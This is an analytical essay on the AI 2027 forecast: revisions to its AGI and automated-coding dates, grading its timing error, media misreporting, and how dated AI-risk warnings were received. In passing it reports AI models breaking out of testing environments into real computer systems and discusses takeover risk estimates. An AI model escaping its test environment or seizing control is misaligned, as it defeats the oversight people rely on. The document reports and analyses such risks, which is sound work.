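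AI 2027 was also written one period at a time until it reached an ending, which tends to make events happen too early. Suppose an event needs two steps, and each step has a 40% chance of taking one year, a 30% chance of taking two and a 30% chance of taking three. A story in which each step takes its most likely time ends after two years. But the chance that both steps take one year is only 16%, and the most likely total is four years, at 33%. A scenario with many steps can therefore end too early even if every step is the most likely one.

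### How the dates moved

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who work for the AI Futures Project, also forecast when coding will be fully automated, which they expect to happen before AGI. In 2025 their milestone was a "superhuman coder". They later replaced it with the slightly easier "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The table gives their median dates, from the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*.

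| Forecast made in | AGI, Kokotajlo | AGI, Lifland | Automated coding, Kokotajlo | Automated coding, Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | 2030 (superhuman coder) |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | About mid 2029 | About mid 2033 | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
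| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved about two and a half years later. If he had assumed a constant monthly chance of AGI arriving, nine months without it would have moved the median by only nine months, so most of the shift came from a change in his views. The wait implied by his median grew from about three years to almost five, then fell back to about three in April 2026.

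Over a longer period, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecast dates have moved much earlier. Kokotajlo's forecasts implied a median of about 2070 in 2018 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021. The delays of 2025 were an exception to this trend, whereas Kurzweil's predicted date for longer lives kept moving later.

One reason for the delays was an error in the forecasters' own model, which came with the scenario. The model used the *time horizon*, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In one version of the model, the horizon first doubled in 4.5 months and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. Any number of doublings then takes less than 45 months in total, so the curve reaches any level by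 about the start of 2029, even if it starts at a nanosecond instead of 15 minutes. The predicted date depended largely on the assumed 10%.

In July 2025, Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033 after corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. In November, he moved it to 2035 because of a new model.

The change in April 2026 came mainly from new measurements. METR's data suggested that time horizons were doubling about every four months, where Kokotajlo had assumed five and a half. If ten doublings were still needed, that alone would bring the date forward by 15 months. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered the time horizon he thought necessary for automated coding from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that brings the date forward by about another six months.

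The next revision moved the date earlier, although someone who had extended the trend in January 2026 would have expected it to move later again, as people in Hohle and Teigen's experiments did with other forecasts.

By August the group had doubts about time horizons, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to automated coding. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* relies more on *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and that coding would be fully automated at an uplift of 20. For the amount above 1 to grow from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. This is close to his April date, though he chose the inputs himself and the full model is more complicated.

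Starting with the August update, the dates were also conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowing it down. Earlier forecasts had been unclear on this point. The group's supporting documents implied that the dates allowed for such slowdowns, but some authors had assumed there would be none. The August dates are therefore not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

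### Measuring the error as a speed

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo measured timing error as the speed of real events relative to the scenario. A speed of 100% means events are on schedule, and 50% means they take twice as long as predicted.

OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the scenario, leading companies reach $500 billion in June, but OpenAI got there in October. It took six months instead of two, about a third of the scenario's speed. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at an annual rate of $20 billion instead of $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%.

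Lifland and Kokotajlo combined such measures into an overall speed of about 65% in February 2026, a figure they still used in April. The result depends on how they combine the measures. Averaging over categories gave between 58% and 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. With newer data, they raised the estimate to about 75% in July and gave a range of 70–90% in August.

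Stretching the scenario's schedule converts a speed into a date. The scenario has coding automated around January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75% speed, this would take 21 / 0.75 = 28 months, until August 2027. The table gives the equivalent dates for other speeds and for superintelligence, whose development ends in December 2027 in the scenario.

| Speed relative to the scenario | Automated coding | Superintelligence |
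|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| 60% | March 2028 | September 2029 |

The calculation assumes a constant speed. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. Including this slowdown in the calculation at 65% speed moved the dates later, to mid 2028 for automated coding and mid 2030 for superintelligence. AI that speeds up research would make the dates earlier.

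An early estimate also rests on very little data. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, found that the predictions for August had essentially come true by the end of September. Progress predicted to take four months had taken five, which is 80% of the predicted speed and would put automated coding in mid 2027. But an error of two weeks in judging when the predictions came true would change the speed to 73% or 89% and move the date by up to three months.

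### Predictions that failed in kind

Progress toward a prediction has a measurable speed only if events are moving toward it. The scenario has China's government merging the country's AI projects and giving priority to computing power in mid-2026, but the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* found no sign of this by August. China may still do it, but nobody can say that it is happening at 75% of the predicted speed. The scenario's estimate that Chinese models would lag the best American ones by about six months was closer to what the update found. A measure based on benchmarks put the gap at about four months.

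The AI 2027 update called public attention to AI the forecast's biggest error. The survey chosen to measure it showed no increase, but the update judged that AI was clearly a bigger public issue than a year earlier and suggested that another measure might have been better. The survey may have been a poor measure, but replacing a measure after it gives a bad result makes a forecast harder to prove wrong. The update was stricter about security. In the scenario, OpenBrain can resist major criminal hackers and disloyal employees by this stage. The update doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI deserved the same rating, because neither was yet secure against its own AI agents.

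The boost that AI gives to AI research is harder to classify. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated it at only about 17% of what the scenario predicted, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of its starting value. This was the most important number in the scenario, since everything after 2026 depends on it. The average speed of 65% does not show how far behind it was.

### The January 2026 headlines

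In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast of when AI might destroy humanity. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027", and that their new horizon for superintelligence was 2034. The Guardian ran the same article under nearly the same headline.

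Both new dates came from a model on the group's website. By default, the site showed the model's result with each parameter set to Lifland's median estimate, and Lifland expects slower progress than Kokotajlo. Setting every parameter to its median can also give a different date from the median of many simulations. The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared this result with the modal year in the scenario's title, and the AI Futures Project complained about the comparison.

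The size of the delay depends on which two dates a reader compares. The table's modal year of 2028 is Ord's figure for Kokotajlo's forecast in early 2026.

| Dates compared | From | To | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's modal years for AGI | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's medians for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| The old mode and Kokotajlo's new median | 2027 | December 2030 | About 3.5 years |
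| The old mode and the website's date for superintelligence | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |

The newspapers were right that the forecasters had moved their dates back. Kokotajlo wrote in November that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. The Irish Examiner also reported that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines. But the newspapers were wrong about the size of the change and whose forecast it was. The AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame because it had not prominently published its new mode or its old medians, and it changed the website to show Kokotajlo's parameters by default.

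The correction did not reach everyone. In *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (October 2026), Voss reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. Neither year was his median at the time, and his dates had since moved earlier twice. All these reports of a retreat appeared before 2027, the scenario's title year.

### A slower forecast

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, worked on AI 2027's original forecast of when superhuman coders would arrive, but disagreed with the result. According to FutureSearch (2025), its forecasters expected such coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did, with a median of 2032. They expected research bottlenecks, companies distracted by selling products, and government intervention.

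During 2025 the AI 2027 team moved toward FutureSearch's later forecast for automated coding. By January 2026 Lifland's median was early 2032, almost the same as FutureSearch's. Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved their forecasts about a year and a half earlier, and in April 2026 FutureSearch moved its own from 2032 to 2031.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) bases its revised dates more on events than on measurements. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic said this ability had emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning, as it does in the scenario. The company gave the model to only about 40 organizations. In the scenario, OpenBrain starts keeping its best model to itself in January 2027, nine months after Anthropic's limited release.

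Other parallels were looser. The scenario has the US Defense Department working closely with the leading AI company, and the government pushing out "AI safety sympathizers". In reality the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused certain uses of its models, and a judge blocked the label. FutureSearch counted this as a resemblance because safety commitments had become a sign of disloyalty in both cases, but the real government tried to cut Anthropic off rather than work more closely with it. The FutureSearch forecaster admitted that a story is hard to grade because nobody can count how many of its details were right.

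A one-year change is small after such dramatic events. The forecaster still thought automated coding was unlikely by March 2027 and expected the same obstacles, but was less sure how much they would slow progress.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

New evidence appeared in November 2026 on the number that had looked worst in February. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and hiring.

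METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate rests mainly on an index of many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

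Lorica, in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work. Outsiders also can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is roughly what 80% of the extra 0.9 would add. They estimate that the scenario reaches this point five months later, so on this measure reality was ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. A rival model that had put it at 20% would have gained at least fivefold in credibility relative to theirs.

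All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. With such a system, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who then expected it soonest, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors' estimates of the chance of AGI before 2028 now range from 35% to 65%.

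Several simple extrapolations give dates within about a year of each other. Projecting the recent rate of progress gives July or September 2027, and projecting employees' reports of uplift gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. These methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement on 2027 is weaker evidence than it looks. If METR's estimate is too high, several of them are wrong.

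Others read the report similarly. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also judged progress to be several months ahead of the scenario. But in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that people were beginning to treat 2027 as the baseline. He argued that a good plan has to work whether or not the crucial events come in 2027.

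The headlines also reversed. In November, Croxton reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year.

Most other forecasters had underestimated AI progress, the opposite of the mistake newspapers described in January. Todd, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts less. Only the leaders of AI companies had overestimated it, by a small margin.

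The new forecasts put more of their authors' credibility at risk in 2027 than the original scenario did. Suppose a skeptic gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by the end of that year. If it doesn't arrive, a forecaster who gave it 20–25%, as Lifland did in 2025, keeps about 80% of their credibility relative to the skeptic, while one who now gives it 65% keeps 37%.

That comparison works only if nobody slows AI development, as the new forecasts assume. Lifland and colleagues are calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would make that assumption false. If companies or governments slow development in 2027, a year without AGI will be much weaker evidence about the forecast's accuracy, and anyone grading the forecast will have to estimate how much of the delay the slowdown caused.

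## How dated AI warnings have been received

Most of the dates given in AI warnings have not yet passed, so few listeners have had a missed date to react to. Since at least 2023, people in the AI safety movement have worried about how listeners will react to missed dates.

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At about the same time, one member of the movement argued that it had won attention too soon, because dangerous AI was most likely more than ten years away. If so, people in 2028 would have seen useful products, some ordinary harms and no catastrophe. They would remember 2023 as an embarrassment, as many remember *The Limits to Growth*, and leaders would be harder to convince just as the danger became real.

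Others in the movement disagreed about what people would conclude from a slow decade. Some expected AI to improve so visibly that nobody would laugh at the old warnings. Some thought that people become less willing to believe a technology is dangerous when they benefit from it and see little harm from it.

The second group described early 2026 fairly well. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that talk of extinction faded after 2023 as people began using AI for work, school and planning children's parties. This happened before the best-known forecast dates, so people can lose interest in a warning even when no predicted date has been missed.

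### A search for failed predictions

By late 2024, people outside the AI safety movement were accusing it of crying wolf. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, said that December that listeners were starting to discount the warnings because AI "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". An advocate of AI safety then read what the critics had written and asked on Twitter for any specific forecast of an AI catastrophe that had proved false. The critics had cited none, and nobody on Twitter sent one. The best-known open letters of 2023 gave no dates. Hinton said that year that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years, a forecast that can't be proved wrong until 2043.

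In 2023 one research group proposed strict rules for any model trained with more than 10²³ calculations, including a duty to pause or withdraw untrustworthy models. Meta had already released such a model to the public, with no catastrophe. A low threshold is a precaution and doesn't predict disaster, but one advocate conceded that such proposals add to the impression of false alarms.

The search was small. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request on Twitter, and most were probably sympathetic to the movement. But the advocate did set a date for giving up the claim, which many forecasters avoid doing. The advocate wrote that if AI capable of taking power from humanity has not appeared by about 2035, it will be fair to say that the movement cried wolf.

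### The release of GPT-2

Critics' most common example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first released only a version with less than a tenth of the full model's parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), explaining that people might use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Headlines called the model "too dangerous to release". OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

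The advocate is right about what OpenAI wrote. The company gave a reason for taking time to study misuse, without predicting a catastrophe or giving a date. The misuse it described came later, with better models. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who thinks people oversell language models, lists cybercrime and misinformation among their immediate problems in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*.

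But the advocate checked what the warners had written, and credibility depends on what listeners remember. Many remember the headline, which sounds like a flat prediction that GPT-2 would do great harm. Nobody could tell from the delay alone, either, whether OpenAI thought serious misuse was 5% likely or 90% likely.

### The White House in August 2025

AI 2027 reached senior officials quickly. Vice President J. D. Vance said he had read it, according to *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025). In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many users, and two White House AI advisers declared the warnings wrong.

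David Sacks wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong", and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* sets out his reasons. He argued that five American companies were competing closely and no model had pulled ahead, that open models offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost, and that AI systems still needed people to set their goals and check their work. These are claims about the pattern of AI progress, which Sacks said could change. They are weak evidence against AI 2027, a scenario that also has close competition in 2025 and in which the leading company's lead stays small until AI automates coding in 2027.

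Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong". But Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI at the time was the end of 2029. He had therefore given only a small probability to its arrival by that August, so its absence could hardly prove him wrong.

Mowshowitz (2025), in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, compared Krishnan to someone who hears a warning of a great war in 1906 and calls it refuted in 1911, or who dismisses the warnings about Covid in February 2020. Both disasters happened, so the comparisons show that a dismissal can be premature, but not that Krishnan's was. His stronger argument is that GPT-5 was a large improvement on GPT-4, in line with the trend, but people had seen so many models in between that the last step felt small.

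Mowshowitz also admitted that one dated forecast had failed. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Mowshowitz put the figure in September at about 40%, and 20–25% for code that went into use. He decided to put less weight on Anthropic's projections, mainly those about how fast people adopt new tools. A reader replied that Amodei had never made clear whether he meant code at Anthropic or everywhere. Amodei presented his claim as a forecast of what AI would do, not as a warning, but a listener who hears both from one company may not distinguish between them.

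GPT-5's disappointing performance gave the advisers a new argument for a policy they already favored, but it was probably not their main reason for it. More than a year earlier, Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (2024) had described how people who wanted faster development had gained control of much of the industry's money and direction. Sacks's post also praised competition among American companies for helping the country win the AI race.

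### Two worries about credibility

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told MIT Technology Review in late 2025 that predicting very early dates for AGI could set up a boy-who-cried-wolf moment. She worried that if AGI did not arrive in 2027, people might stop listening even to researchers who had never given such a date. She thought this would be unfair to anyone who had called 2027 only 20% likely.

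In Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces the interviews, the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered that the case for AI safety "isn't about imminence". Toner herself pointed out that most experts once expected AGI in many decades and now expect it in anywhere from a few years to 20. She said that even a 30-year timeline would justify having many people work on the problem.

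Russell's answer is true of his own argument, but it doesn't remove the problem. An official who thinks dangerous AI is 20 years away can reasonably put off a costly law, so anyone asking for action now has to give a reason to hurry. The newest forecasts also make Toner's test more severe, because several prominent forecasters now expect an AI that outperforms human researchers to arrive in 2027.

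Marcus thinks people in power believed the warnings too much. He argues that when the "doomers" announced that AGI was near, they gave AI companies free publicity and convinced the US government that language models were vital to the nation. The government then tried to take control of the technology, and fear of losing to China sped up the race that the "doomers" wanted to slow. He also thinks people may ignore the alarm when AGI does come.

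A warning can convince people that AI will be powerful without making them more cautious. It is less clear whether this has happened. Marcus says only that hype was "perhaps" part of the reason for the Pentagon's hostility to Anthropic, and officials could have learned the value of AI from the companies or from using it. Marcus also had a stake in the argument, having said in summer 2025 that expecting AGI in two to three years did not "pass the sniff test". One of his reasons was that he saw no evidence of AI outcompeting human scientists. That reason has weakened, because AI systems have since made new contributions to theoretical physics, as Kestin and Soares (2026) note in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

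### The alarm of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, saying that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He warned that some people working on AI thought it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. The Associated Press' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

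Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

His number was similar to earlier ones listed in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, including Hinton's 10–20% and Amodei's 25% chance, given in 2025, that things go "really, really badly". None of those had caused such alarm, but by September OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained access to real computer systems. A resignation is also better evidence than an interview that the warner means it, because the warner gives up a job.

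The reaction also shows that a low probability can frighten people if the loss is large enough. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one in ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback and had joined OpenAI's board in September, spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November. He saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). The same month, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that AI misalignment would seriously disrupt ordinary life within a year. His examples included death, enslavement, the release of bioweapons and major wars.

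The table shows how much credibility these warners would keep if the event did not happen by the stated date, relative to a skeptic who gave it a 1% chance.

| Warner | Stated chance | Period ends | Share of credibility kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris | Maybe 20% | November 2027 | 81% |
| Christiano | "A high risk" | November 2029 | 76% if he meant 25%, 51% if he meant 50% |
| Hubinger | Over 10% | September 2036 | At most 91% |

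### Why critics dismissed the warnings

Many critics in 2026 questioned the warners' motives or priorities and did not mention a missed date. Axios reports that some saw Hubinger's post, published weeks before Anthropic was due to go public, as fear marketing. Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt. When the heads of rival companies backed a slowdown later that month, MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition (2026) asked whether they wanted to reduce risk or limit damage to their reputations. It argued that the models in the summer's hacking incidents were badly trained rather than too clever.

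Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepted that the warners believed what they said but saw no reason for anyone else to believe them. He wrote that nearly the whole AI safety community also belongs to the Rationalists, a movement centered in the San Francisco area. If so, agreement within the community is weaker evidence than it looks, because its members may have taken their views from each other. The argument applies less to Hinton, who gives a similar estimate after a career in academic research.

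Critics on the left disagreed with each other. On September 14, Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centers and military AI. The same day, in another left-leaning publication, Futrelle (2026) told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*.

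In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) blames the tone of the warnings. He writes that Hubinger announced a chance of human extinction as if it were a fun fact, and that Shlegeris obscured his own estimate with dry qualifications. When Wennerberg asked at a book talk why people who worry about extinction and people who protest against data centers have so little to do with each other, the audience laughed.

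### The argument from past alarms

Another common reply is that earlier predictions of doom failed. The Irish Times' *AI is the latest obsession of the doomsday merchants* (2023) listed AI alongside nuclear war, the ozone layer and climate change. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites writers who announced an age of famine in 1964 and, in the early 1970s, called a world population of 4 billion, half of today's, unsustainable.

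These lists mix several kinds of failure. The ozone disaster may well have been prevented, because governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the layer. Other lists include alarms that were never about the end of the world. A technology investor said in 2024 that people had once thought this about "everything from trains to electricity". The advocate who had looked for failed AI predictions checked, and found that people had feared trains would drive passengers mad and electricity would cause accidents like the one that killed a New York lineman in 1889. The advocate found no experts who expected either to cause extinction.

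In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) quotes the scholar Hans Morgenthau, who wrote in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" toward a nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. Mueller argues that Morgenthau lost credibility as the years went by because he had been so certain. He considers AI alarmists more careful, because someone who gave a 10% chance of human extinction can claim to have been 90% right if humanity is still here in ten years.

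Mueller is correct that survival would hardly count against Hubinger, though a skeptic who said 1% would have done slightly better. Outcomes can't settle the dispute between them within a decade, so listeners have to judge the causes Hubinger cites, such as whether anyone has found a way to control AI systems more capable than people.

Mueller also approvingly quotes a *New York Times* editorial arguing that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. That is a reason to expect survival, but only if people take some warnings seriously enough to act.

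### What the public believes

The public seems at least as worried as before. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults in late September, just over two weeks after Coxon's resignation. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans) and 8% too slowly.

The survey did not ask whether people believed the warnings about extinction, and those who answered "too quickly" may have had other concerns in mind. A truck driver interviewed for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) said his main concern was losing his job.

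Americans expected AGI sooner than most forecasters did. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports that in a 2023 survey, the median respondent expected AGI in two years, or by 2025, and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than people. The 2026 survey asked different questions, so the change in opinion can't be measured, but there is no sign that people were reassured when that date passed.

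Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) surveyed 1,026 people in Sweden between June and October 2024 for *When Will AI Transform Society?* Only 28% thought that AI would ever do all jobs as well as people, and those who did generally expected it to take more than 20 years. People with these expectations will not feel misled when an earlier predicted date passes. Yet 34% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, so some respondents must have expected AI to escape control without ever being able to do every human job, which most warnings treat as an earlier step.

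A warning can still persuade people in person. In March 2026 Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of stopping AI development, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares polled the audience before and after on the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent loss of human power if nobody restrained the companies. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose most, by 12 points, among people who had known only a little about the subject.

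| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Did not change it | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and began far more worried than most people. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the risk at 5%. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and the second poll came right after the event, when people may have felt some pressure to agree. The result therefore gives little idea of how long the change lasted or how people who stayed away would have reacted.

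### Does an earlier date persuade anyone?

The Harvard poll did not involve dates, but an experiment in March 2024 varied them. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some of 2,440 American adults that AI might cause large job losses, giving the date as 2026, 2030 or 2060. *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the earlier dates generally made people no more concerned than the later ones. The earlier dates also did not increase support for job retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Taken together, the warnings raised concern about unemployment but did not change which policies people supported.

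UC Merced's press release *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes people given earlier dates as slightly more anxious, which is a little stronger than the study's own summary. It adds that the dates did not meaningfully change people's own estimates of when the job losses would come.

If extinction warnings work like the job-loss warnings in Menon and Zhang's experiment, naming an earlier year gains a forecaster little with the public and risks more credibility later. But losing a job is a much more familiar danger than extinction, and participants saw only one short message. The experiment also measured reactions before any of its dates had passed. The first, 2026, is now nearly over. Menon and Zhang could survey the same people again to see whether those who heard 2026 now trust AI forecasts less than those who heard 2060.

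### Concern and action

About 8 in 10 Americans in the AP-NORC survey said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but this did not lead the government to act. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Donald Trump has resisted a slowdown, arguing that China would gain an advantage. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, responded to Coxon by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

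Neither party has much to gain from the public's concern. In the same survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI, but the survey did not measure how many would change their vote over it.

Competition with China was probably a more important reason for the White House to reject the warnings, from the start, than the belief that AGI was far away. In 2025 Krishnan argued that the date was wrong, but Sacks had already mentioned the rivalry with China in his post. By October 2026 forecasters had moved their dates earlier twice that year, and the heads of the leading AI companies were asking for a slowdown. If the dates had been the main objection, the administration should have become more receptive as the evidence changed. It still opposed a slowdown, and Trump cited China. Even a forecaster with a perfect record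 on dates might have changed little.

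## Ways to state an uncertain date for AI risk

People who agree about the danger of AI answer in different ways when asked how soon that danger will come. Some name a year, while others give a range, name a sign to watch for, set a date on which they will reconsider, or refuse to name a year at all.

### Naming a year

Kokotajlo and colleagues named a year partly so that people could check them. They write on the AI 2027 website that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, and that concrete predictions and public disagreement with them make it possible to "evaluate years later who was right". Kokotajlo had published an earlier, shorter scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He got many things wrong but foresaw sweeping export controls on AI chips, training runs costing $100 million and models that reason in steps before they answer.

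A dated story also gets attention. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says people often talked about an AI takeover without working out what one would look like, and that a story feels more real than an abstract argument. The response was larger than he expected. The group could also still take part in politics after naming an early year, at least before that year came. The AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026.

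Each detail makes a story less likely to come true as a whole. For instance, the AI 2027 scenario gives its AI one specific set of goals, which the team thought perhaps 10–20% likely. Choosing the most likely outcome at every step doesn't make the whole story likely, because it leaves out surprises. In Lifland's example, an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month would be left out of every month of such a story, but the chance of at least one over two years is 52%. He thinks AI 2027 probably had too few surprises.

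Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superhuman AI for about two decades, thinks naming the year was a mistake. In the comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025), he wrote that the title was "sacrificing credibility come 2027 on the altar of pretending to be a prophet". He added that its authors had made short-term gains at the expense of more cooperative people. Forecasters share a reputation, so one group's wrong date can damage the credibility of others.

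Kokotajlo replied that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had objected. For a while Kokotajlo had argued for "What Superintelligence Looks Like", though he ranked two titles containing 2027 above it in the team's survey. He now thinks "What Superintelligence Looks Like" is the only title that would have been better than the one they chose. Another participant pointed out that it would have been misleading, because only about seven paragraphs of the scenario describe what superintelligence looks like.

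Others in the discussion defended the year. One argued that people who believe the danger is close should say so loudly, so that others can respond in time and correct them if they are wrong. Another thought the title would hardly matter. On this view, nobody will mind the year if AI clearly no longer looks like an ordinary technology by the end of 2027, and "AI 2029" would have looked just as bad if AI still looks ordinary then. The second half of this argument is too strong. If the predicted AI arrived in 2030, a title naming 2029 would have missed by one year instead of three, and many listeners would have forgiven that.

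The authors had tried to prevent the misunderstanding with a footnote on the scenario's front page. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* quotes the footnote, which said that their median was later than the dates in the story and that the story showed "something like our mode". Few people seem to have taken this in. Lifland told AXRP that the title led more people to focus on the exact year than the team had expected.

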